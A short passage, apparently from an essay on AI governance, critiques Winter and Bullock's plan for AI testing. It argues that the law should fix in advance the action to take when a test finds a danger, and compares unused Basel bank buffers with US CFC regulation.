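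The weakness of Winter and Bullock's plan is that somebody must still decide to act, possibly when AI is more profitable than ever. Many bank regulators could have used the Basel buffer but never did. The plan would be stronger if the law also specified in advance what must happen when tests find a particular danger. A legal duty of this kind kept American regulators working on CFCs after political interest had faded.
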